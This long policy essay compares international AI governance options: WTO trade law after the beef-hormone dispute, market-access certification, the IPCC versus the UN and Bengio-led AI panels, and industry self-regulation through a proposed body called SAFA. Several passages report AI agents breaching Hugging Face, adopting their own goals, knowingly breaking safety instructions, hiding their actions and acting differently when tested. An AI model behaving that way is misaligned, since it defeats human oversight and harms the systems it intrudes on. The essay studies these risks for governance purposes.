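European consumers turned against growth hormones around 1980, after Italian authorities found a synthetic oestrogen in baby food made from veal. Over the next decade the European Community (later part of the EU) banned six hormones for fattening cattle. From 1989 it also refused to import meat from treated animals, which American and Canadian farmers produced in large quantities. JECFA had assessed five of the six hormones and considered their residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly. The United States retaliated with tariffs on roughly US$93 million of European goods a year, but its legal case was weak until 1995, when the SPS Agreement took effect and the Codex Commission turned JECFA's conclusions into standards.

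The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996 and won before a panel the next year. The panel thought that "based on" in Article 3.1 meant the same as "conform to" in Article 3.2. On that reading, any country that departed from the Codex would have had to justify itself, and voluntary standards would have become close to law. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, rejected the panel's interpretation. It held that a country can base a measure on a standard while adopting only part of it. It also held that choosing a higher level of protection is a country's right, not an exception it must prove it qualifies for, so the complaining country has to make its case first.

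Europe still lost, because its ban failed the test in Article 5.1. The Appellate Body defined risk assessment fairly broadly. An assessment did not have to quantify the risk, it could include the danger that farmers would misuse the drugs, and a responsible government could follow a minority of respected scientists. But the European studies looked at whether these hormones can cause cancer in general and did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle.

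George Lucier, one of the experts advising the panel, gave the closest thing to direct evidence. He estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would result from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogen. He had not studied the question himself, and the Appellate Body found that a single opinion of this kind was not enough to support the ban. Europe lost because it lacked research on the specific hazard. The small size of the risk did not count against the ban, since a government may decide to tolerate no added risk at all.

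Europe kept the ban anyway. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators authorised the United States to retaliate against US$116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million, to match the exports that each had lost. The United States imposed duties of 100% on goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. The duties hurt the producers, but Europe as a whole could absorb them. A poor country that depended on a few exports might have had to give in. The treaty gave the Codex force by exposing countries that departed from it to trade retaliation, which a large economy could withstand.

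The EU also commissioned the research it had lacked. In 2003 it made its ban on the hormone oestradiol permanent, on the ground that oestradiol causes cancer, and provisionally kept its ban on the other five hormones under Article 5.7. It then argued that the retaliation should end. A new panel consulted six scientists and ruled against the EU in March 2008. Two of the six, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in JECFA's evaluations of the hormones.

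In October 2008 the Appellate Body found that the panel had treated the EU unfairly. The EU was disputing evaluations that two scientists had worked on, and the panel had in effect asked those scientists to judge criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body also disagreed with the panel's strict approach to Article 5.7, and held that a government can still show that the evidence is insufficient even where an international standard exists. It set aside the panel's main findings on the science but did not have enough facts to decide the matter, and the retaliation remained lawful.

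The tariffs eventually ended under a 2009 deal in which the United States agreed to drop them in stages and the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of beef from untreated cattle. The ban is still in place.

The 2008 ruling would be hard to apply to any tribunal on frontier AI. Toxicology is a large field, so the panel could have found experts who had never worked for JECFA. An AI tribunal would find it much harder to recruit experts who had never worked for a developer, tested its models or advised on the standards in dispute.

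### Making weak rules costly

An AI treaty modeled on the SPS Agreement would mainly put pressure on governments with strict rules. Exporters complain about countries that are stricter than the Codex, because strict rules keep their goods out. They have no reason to complain about a country with a looser limit, such as one that allows 50 micrograms of ractopamine in its own meat. Advocates of AI standards worry mostly about governments that regulate too little, so they need a mechanism that penalizes weak rules. Food law does this only indirectly, since importers may turn away meat that exceeds the Codex limit.

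The most detailed proposal for such a mechanism in AI is modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but leaves penalties to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States, and the EU and China have related rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) on the same lines, which would certify countries rather than companies. Participating states would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

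To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet the international standard and an agency able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues outline a version with three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model above a threshold of training compute, for example 10²⁴ operations. Scholefield and colleagues note that this is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

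This design has considerable advantages. National regulators would inspect their own developers, so the American government would not have to admit foreign inspectors to its leading laboratories. A small country without specialists could ask the IAIO to do the monitoring for it. Certification could also require each state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government would have to change the rules to spare an offender, whereas under most treaties governments have to take action to punish one.

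Trager and colleagues support the idea by citing similar regimes. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite many thousands of times more passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is good evidence that this kind of pressure changes laws. They acknowledge that its effect on money laundering itself is much less certain. An IAIO could similarly certify countries for having excellent laws while their laboratories remain dangerous.

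Other advocates would start with whichever importing countries are willing, as Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in the opinion outlet Project Syndicate in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), the two want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Developers would have to accept testing before deployment and independent audits. The countries would also share test facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr hope to have a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have already endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

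The argument for starting there is that it does not require American or Chinese consent. The rule could also spread beyond the region. When the EU adopted its data-protection law in 2016, Apple, Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers, and the law influenced company policies or national laws in at least 120 countries. Some scientists from both superpowers also favour the mechanism. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao suggested that an international body could set standards and that states could enforce them by limiting market access. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

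A shared licence would make the offer more attractive to developers. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement already contains the principle, since it requires an importing country to accept another country's different safety measures if the exporter shows that they achieve the protection the importer wants. The Venice group also asked states to recognise one another's safety frameworks. A developer could then submit a model once and sell it in every participating country, so it would have a commercial reason to prefer the common standard to a dozen national ones.

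The difficulty is that importing countries may need frontier AI more than its developers need them. Europe could easily refuse American beef because it had plenty of its own. A country that refused the best American models would have to use weaker ones, and its companies and armed forces might fall behind. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Allies lost access too, and in Leicht's account Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. Customers cannot easily threaten to boycott a supplier that can cut them off almost by accident. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers keep their collective efforts modest and aim to preserve choice and bargaining power.

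These objections are stronger against a demand for costly changes, such as a long delay in releasing a model, than against a demand for an audit or a test that a developer could pass in a few weeks. Few companies would give up their revenue from Europe, India and Japan together to avoid an inspection. Market access therefore looks more suitable for enforcing a modest common minimum than for forcing a developer to stop.

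### What existing trade law would add

The SPS Agreement would not cover AI safety standards, because it applies only to hazards such as pests, disease and contaminants in food. Other product rules fall under another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation follows such a standard and serves one of the aims listed in the treaty, such as safety or national security, it is presumed under Article 2.5 not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted.

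In 2002, the Appellate Body ruled for Peru against the EU under Article 2.4. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, while a Codex standard allowed related fish to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". For AI, the presumption in Article 2.5 would probably be more useful. If Brazil required a containment test that an international standard also required, the United States would find it harder to challenge the test as protectionism.

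Unlike the SPS Agreement, which names the Codex, the TBT Agreement does not name a standard-setter. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that a body's standards count as international only if the body is open to all WTO members on equal terms. A commission modelled on the ICRP, which chooses its own members, would have trouble meeting that condition, and so would SAFA, the body planned by three American developers. Choosing its own members protects the ICRP from governments, but the same practice could deprive an AI commission of support from trade law. One solution is to divide the work as the Codex does, with independent scientists preparing the assessment and a body open to every government adopting the standard.

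Trager and colleagues think that import and export controls on AI would be compatible with trade law, which has exceptions for safety and for essential security interests, although they accept that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. The controls might also have to pass a necessity test, in which a WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how severely it restricts trade, and would ask whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. It would be easy to establish that public safety is important, but harder to show that a particular test or compute threshold makes people safer. The EU lost the hormone case because it lacked that kind of specific evidence.

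WTO rulings also have less force than they did in 1998. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a country that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by filing an appeal.

### What a border can stop

The Codex works partly because importing countries can inspect food when it arrives. A customs officer can hold a container of pork while a laboratory measures the ractopamine in a sample. But testing has limits even for food. Cattle produce oestradiol naturally, so a residue test cannot reliably show whether a farmer gave them more. The EU therefore accepts American beef from farms in a programme that certifies their cattle as untreated, which means it relies on oversight in the exporting country, much as Trager and colleagues want importing states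 to do with AI.

A frontier model usually reaches foreign customers as a service. The model stays in a data centre, perhaps in Virginia, and users in São Paulo send it requests over the internet. The TBT Agreement applies to goods, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards less force. Under the services agreement, panels must take account of such standards in some disputes, but there is no presumption like the one in Article 2.5. A government can still enforce its rules in practice by fining a developer's local office, forbidding local firms to buy from the developer or ordering network providers to block access. These measures should work against a large company that wants to do business in the country, although determined users would find ways round them.

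Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, for anyone to download. A trade restriction can do very little after that, because thousands of people may already have copies, which they can run without the developer's help and modify to remove safeguards. Unlike a contaminated shipment of meat, which harms a limited number of people, weights can be copied without limit, so the standard has to apply before publication, in the country where the developer works.

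Trager and colleagues would have importing states refuse products if an uncertified country's AI contributed to them. This rule would also be hard to enforce. If an engineer used a model from such a country to write part of a car's braking software, the code would contain no residue for a laboratory to detect, so customs officers would depend on records from every supplier. Trager and colleagues point out that the timber trade already tracks certified wood from forest to shop this way. But a log is much easier to track than a few hundred lines of code, and they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

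Banning a product also does not always protect the country that bans it. Europeans who never ate hormone-treated beef avoided whatever risk it carried, but a ban on OpenAI's products in Australia would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering an Australian government website. An import ban also does not apply to a model that its developer is still testing, as in several of the 2026 incidents. Importing countries would have to make access conditional on how a developer trains, tests and contains its models at home, including models that it never sells. Trade law is less settled on conditions about production methods than on conditions about the product itself. Military systems would be exempt, since the IAIO would cover only civilian AI.

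Computer chips are the part of the AI industry that most resembles food, because they are physical goods. A few countries control their supply, and a developer needs large quantities of them to train a dangerous model. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China. A chip standard could affect models that are never sold, unlike a standard that applied only to finished products.

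But the countries that control chips use that power for other purposes. The present restrictions have more to do with rivalry than with safety standards, and Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips. China would have little reason to meet an international standard if it expected Washington to refuse the chips anyway. American allies might also use their influence to get something other than safety. The research group Forethought discusses a deal in which allies would keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to frontier models. An ally that made this deal would have less leverage to demand safety.

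## Experts assess and governments decide: the IPCC and the AI panels

The ICRP and the Codex Alimentarius Commission both publish limits that a government can copy into its own law. The IPCC instead assesses how the climate is changing, how sure scientists are and what different responses would achieve, but leaves the choice of response to governments. Frontier AI already has two panels that work roughly this way, one with British support and one under the UN.

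The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. In 2021, for example, it estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. The difference is about two and a half years of emissions at recent rates. The IPCC did not recommend which chance to take, whereas the ICRP compared a similar set of doses and risks and recommended one.

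### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Each report starts with a meeting where experts draft an outline, which the member governments must then approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments then selects from the nominees, looking for expertise and a spread of regions and disciplines.

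The authors survey the published research and send their drafts out for review. Other experts comment first, normally for eight weeks under rules the IPCC has used. Experts and governments then comment on a revised draft, and governments alone review the summary. The authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments.

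Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments "accept" the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without debating its wording, but "approve" the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line. According to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, an IPCC statement describes this approval as word-by-word and by consensus.

The authors attend the approval session and can refuse any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. But because approval requires consensus, a determined government can keep a true sentence out of the summary over the authors' objections.

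### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report by Working Group III, the part of the IPCC that studies ways to cut emissions. The draft summary had figures showing emissions by country income group. Emissions were growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. Several developing countries objected, and the figures were cut from the summary but stayed in the longer technical documents.

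The objection had some basis. The UN climate treaty of 1992 gives heavier duties to a fixed list of developed countries, and governments were negotiating a successor to its existing commitments. A chart that divided the world by present income could have strengthened the case for moving some of the burden to countries such as China. An equally accurate chart of emissions per person, or of total emissions since 1850, would have drawn attention to different countries. Still, a minister who read only the summary missed information that the experts had wanted to include.

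Defenders of the procedure reply that approval commits governments to the findings. In 2021 member governments, including the major oil exporters, approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A delegation that disputes this in treaty talks has to explain why it approved the statement earlier. On this view, it is reasonable to lose a few figures in order to get a text that no government can dismiss as somebody else's opinion.

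Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He argues that heavy government involvement can make a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation can lead policymakers to ignore its findings.

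### Two AI panels without an approval session

Britain started the older of the two AI panels at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a survey of what scientists know about the safety of advanced AI, according to its *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in early 2026.

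More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the text, so governments can object to a finding but cannot remove it. The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on one government's support and, to a large extent, on one scientist's reputation.

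The second body has a firmer legal basis. In August 2025 the UN's member states agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The members must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter thematic briefs. Their mandate excludes military AI.

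Governments argued over how much influence they should have on the new panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and some way to give the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution shows signs of a compromise. Under a UN General Assembly draft from July 2025, the Secretary-General would choose candidates for their expertise and for balance between regions and sexes. The version adopted in August added "due consideration to nominations from Member States".

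More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them all in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, those of the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

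The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close ties to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39.

The members held their first meeting online in March 2026. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 1 July they published a preliminary report, and their first comprehensive one is due in 2027. Governments can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the UN Panel's findings do not need approval from any government or the UN.

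| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, from nominations by governments and observers | A chair commissioned by the British government | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who settles the summary | Governments and authors together | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Can one government block a sentence? | Yes, in the summary | No | No |
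| Usual time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | One year |

### What the UN Panel found

The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers subjects from crop forecasting to child safety, but its findings on safety testing are the most relevant to standards. The companies that build frontier models largely design the methods for evaluating them. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they restrict a model, without standardised tests or outside verification. The panel's members conclude that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft are assessed independently.

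Better access would solve only part of the problem, because the tests are becoming less reliable. Models may have memorised the answers during training. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, so these can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and could behave differently as a result. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that agents sometimes violate them.

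In a press release on the report (2026), the UN Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This creates what the members call an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late.

The report also lists questions on which the members could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps terrorists and other non-state groups use biological weapons. Studies suggest that AI is steadily lowering the expertise required, but the members consider the extent of the risk poorly understood. The ICRP can estimate harm from a radiation dose, but nothing in the July report would let a regulator do the same with a model's test score.

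In September the members issued their first thematic brief, on how agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026). According to the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the more obvious lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The members consider it graver that present training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

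The brief came out about two months after the breach, which is very fast for an official scientific body. But the members released it as an unedited advance version while world leaders were meeting in New York, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A government could reasonably treat the brief as an early warning, but it would be weak support for a detailed containment standard.

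The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Panel's July report cites the International AI Safety Report for several important claims, including the one about developers' goodwill. If both publish the same finding, two groups of scientists did not necessarily reach it separately.

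### The case for stopping at assessment

The main reason to limit expert panels to assessment is that it leaves risk management to ministers, whom citizens can vote out for getting the balance wrong. Even if researchers established that a new model doubled a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, whether to delay the model would still depend on how much a society minds a small risk of a very large disaster.

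Limiting a panel to assessing evidence also gives opponents less reason to attack its science. If experts recommend a limit, everyone who would lose by it has a reason to attack both the estimate behind it and the experts themselves. In the beef-hormone dispute, JECFA's evaluations drew this kind of attack once they affected trade, and the EU successfully objected to two scientists who had worked on them.

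A further advantage is that rival governments can share an account of the facts without agreeing on what to do. The UN Panel includes two Chinese members, two Americans and a Russian. When it was appointed, China's delegate wanted it to focus on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, while Britain's stressed scientific rigour. The same governments probably could not have agreed in 2025 on a body with power to delay a model.

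Giving up the power to recommend presumably won the UN Panel the support of some doubtful governments, but not that of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. The United States voted against the panel even though it cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

It is also hard to assess without recommending. The July report calls for "proactive investment" to make AI systems reflect more languages and cultures. It also describes continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists as critical, and names a UN-based platform as a promising place for it. These recommendations may be good, but they go beyond assessment, and they come from a body that the UN created. An IPCC author would probably have had to rewrite the passage on the platform as a comparison of several possible venues,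 with the evidence for each.

Even choosing what to study involves values. A panel that devotes ten pages to loss of control and two to discrimination suggests to governments that loss of control deserves more attention, even if it recommends nothing. The IPCC handles this by having governments agree on the outline. The UN Panel's members have much more freedom to set their own priorities, so they have more need to explain them.

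### How much say governments should have

The 2014 episode shows the likely harm of giving governments more influence over the UN Panel's text. According to the July report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. American and Chinese companies together account for most of the industry, and under the IPCC's consensus rule either government could delete any sentence in the summary about its own companies' safety record. The scientists could reject false additions but could not prevent such omissions.

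While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a middle course. An expert committee whose members had no direct ties to industry or government would have carried out the assessment. The Secretary-General would have drawn up the list of members, and a separate Advisory Council would have approved it. Companies could have advised through their own council, and each of the committee's working groups could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. The working groups would have published preliminary drafts as soon as they approved them, so that anyone could see what changed before the final version.

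That last provision might do more to protect the scientists than a formal veto. If a government had a finding softened after the draft was public, journalists could compare the two texts. The IPCC's full reports offer similar protection. The figures deleted from the 2014 summary remained available there, but few people read the full reports.

Another compromise would let governments amend a report only by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block a finding or remove a sentence. If all 193 UN members took part, an amendment would need 129 votes, and the bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134. If the whole bloc voted together, which would be rare, it could rewrite the text without help from any of the countries that host the leading Western developers. The United States would then have little reason to feel bound by the result. The rule would give up most of the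 commitment from governments that makes the IPCC's approval worthwhile.

Leaving the text to the experts looks like the better choice for an annual report on AI. The July report took about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Negotiating each line with governments would have taken much of that time, and the main benefit would have been to commit them to findings that might need revision the following year. Without that commitment, the UN Panel must persuade governments that its members reached their conclusions honestly, and its critics say it has not yet done enough to show this.

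### What the critics want published

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that outsiders had no way to check the panel's independence. They did not accuse its members of bias, and said they had found no evidence of capture. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism did not come from people who wanted it to fail.

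Their first complaint is about the panel's funding. The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The July report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It does not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from help in kind. A government that paid a tenth of the panel's costs would have much less influence than one that paid most of them, and readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth, although publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing.

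Resolution 79/325 requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, when nominated and afterwards, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues want full public declarations and a standing committee that could make members withdraw from topics on which they have a conflict. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the total, whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Their knowledge of how such companies work may be useful, but readers of the chapter on safety testing would want to know whether any of the four helped to write it.

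Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC, by contrast, keeps individual forms confidential and has a committee review them. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which covers its leaders and authors, the test is whether a reasonable person could question or dismiss the work because of a conflict. The critics are therefore asking for more openness than the IPCC provides. That seems justified in a field where a few companies control so much of the evidence and pay so many of the experts.

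They also object to how the report handles disagreement. The members state that it represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point, but they do not say which points divided them. The IPCC attaches a defined level of confidence or probability to its main findings, so that "likely", for instance, means a chance of at least 66%. The July report gives readers much less guidance. Members differ in emphasis, at least in public. On the day the September brief came out, one of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, was asked about a former Anthropic employee and told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). At the same event, Bengio said that experts still disagreed about what could plausibly be extrapolated from the evidence. An assessment would be more useful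 if it set out those disagreements for each finding.

Another criticism is that the members warn against relying on developers' tests but then rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This is partly unavoidable, because their mandate is to synthesise existing research, they have no laboratory or right to inspect models, and private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Climate scientists can check one another's work against temperature records from many public agencies, but AI assessors often have only the company's figures. The members could still state who produced each important result and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it.

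Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter the UN Panel's conclusions, as they can the IPCC's summary. The evidence suggests they cannot. The resolution contains no approval step, and the members state that they had full discretion over the content. The UN University employed the staff who helped with drafting, but they answered to the members on substance. The critics' request for a clearer separation from the UN's digital technology office is still reasonable, because that office coordinates the secretariat and has its own policy aims.

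The UN Panel does not appear to have replied publicly or issued new rules on conflicts of interest. Britain's delegate had already made some of the requests in February, when the General Assembly appointed the members, urging them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Oweke says the founding resolution had left all of this open because governments could not agree on it. The members had only a few months to set up working methods and produce a report. That partly excuses the shortcomings in July, but it will be a poor excuse in 2027.

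### An assessment sets no limit on anyone

Better disclosure would make the UN Panel more trustworthy, but it would not oblige developers to do anything. A company could have agreed with all of the July report and released an untested model the next day without breaking any UN Panel rule. The IPCC has the same weakness. It published its first assessment in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Emissions might well have risen further without the IPCC, and its reports gave treaty negotiators a common starting point. But governments have mostly known the likely effects of their emissions and have often decided that cutting them was too expensive.

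In radiation protection, assessment works well because other institutions act on it. UNSCEAR assesses the evidence but sets no limits, and the ICRP turns such evidence into recommendations. The UN Panel has no equivalent of the ICRP to do this with its findings. When its members report that developers define their own risk thresholds, no other international body is responsible for defining better ones.

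An assessment body could also write measurement methods without deciding how much risk to accept. The IPCC writes methods for estimating national greenhouse gas emissions, and countries must use them when they report under the Paris Agreement. These methods make it harder for a country to hide how much it emits, but they don't set limits on its emissions. A panel on AI could similarly specify how to test a model for skill in cyberattack, how many attempts to allow and what to publish afterwards, while governments decided which results were unacceptable. This would address the July report's criticism that companies design their own tests. It would probably require a new mandate, since resolution 79/325 provides only for a synthesis of existing research.

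Common methods are not enough to address the evidence dilemma, however. If proof of danger may arrive too late, somebody has to impose a provisional restriction before that proof exists, as Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows governments to do for food. The UN Panel's members can explain why waiting is risky, but they cannot impose such a restriction.

Some governments now want an institution with more power. On the day of the September brief, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction and control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed their initiative. He also drew attention to a call for governments to consider a new international institution, dpa-AFX reports. It could write standards, make it possible to check compliance and convene governments when models reached certain levels of capability. The UN Panel could supply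 such an institution with evidence, but its present mandate does not allow it to write the standards.

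## The case for keeping standards with developers or elected governments

Many people would rather not have an independent scientific body write safety standards. Some in the industry think developers should write them, because developers know the models best. Others think only elected governments should decide how much risk the public has to accept.

### Why developers might write better rules

When a model misbehaves, its developer can read the logs, rerun the task with one instruction changed, and retrain the model. The UN Panel's members complained in July that outsiders see much less. A defender of self-regulation can use that complaint to argue that if most of the knowledge is inside the companies, people who work there should draft the standards.

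Developers can also act much faster than the Codex Commission or a national legislature. If a laboratory discovered on Monday that its agents could get past a common network filter, it could change its containment rules by Friday. Rivals that belonged to the same standards body could follow within weeks.

Companies also sometimes have a selfish reason to police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they expected another accident anywhere to turn the public against every reactor. INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it, and a bad grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums. AI developers have a similar reason to police one another, since one company's escaped agents lead to demands for rules on all developers.

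The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best precedent for self-regulation, but it had help from a federal regulator. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. After the closure, a scathing letter from INPO's president to the company's board helped force out its top executives. Most utilities of that period were also local monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing what they knew, whereas Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

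### How FINRA works

AI developers cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, tests brokers before they can practise, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. The firms fund FINRA through fees, but its by-laws require board members from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside.

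FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, but the SEC oversees its rules and penalties. FINRA must send proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and has at most 240 days to approve or reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative and hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. Certain minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI regulator could use the same procedure for urgent containment rules, which would keep much of the speed of self-regulation without giving up public control.

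Even with these powers, the system has failed badly. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering the largest investment fraud on record. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving detailed complaints.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI backed by the US government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he was open to a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and that he compared the proposed body to FINRA.

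The White House drafted an executive order on a body with federal oversight, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, instead blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since opposition from two such powerful executives could have turned the administration against the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

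OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

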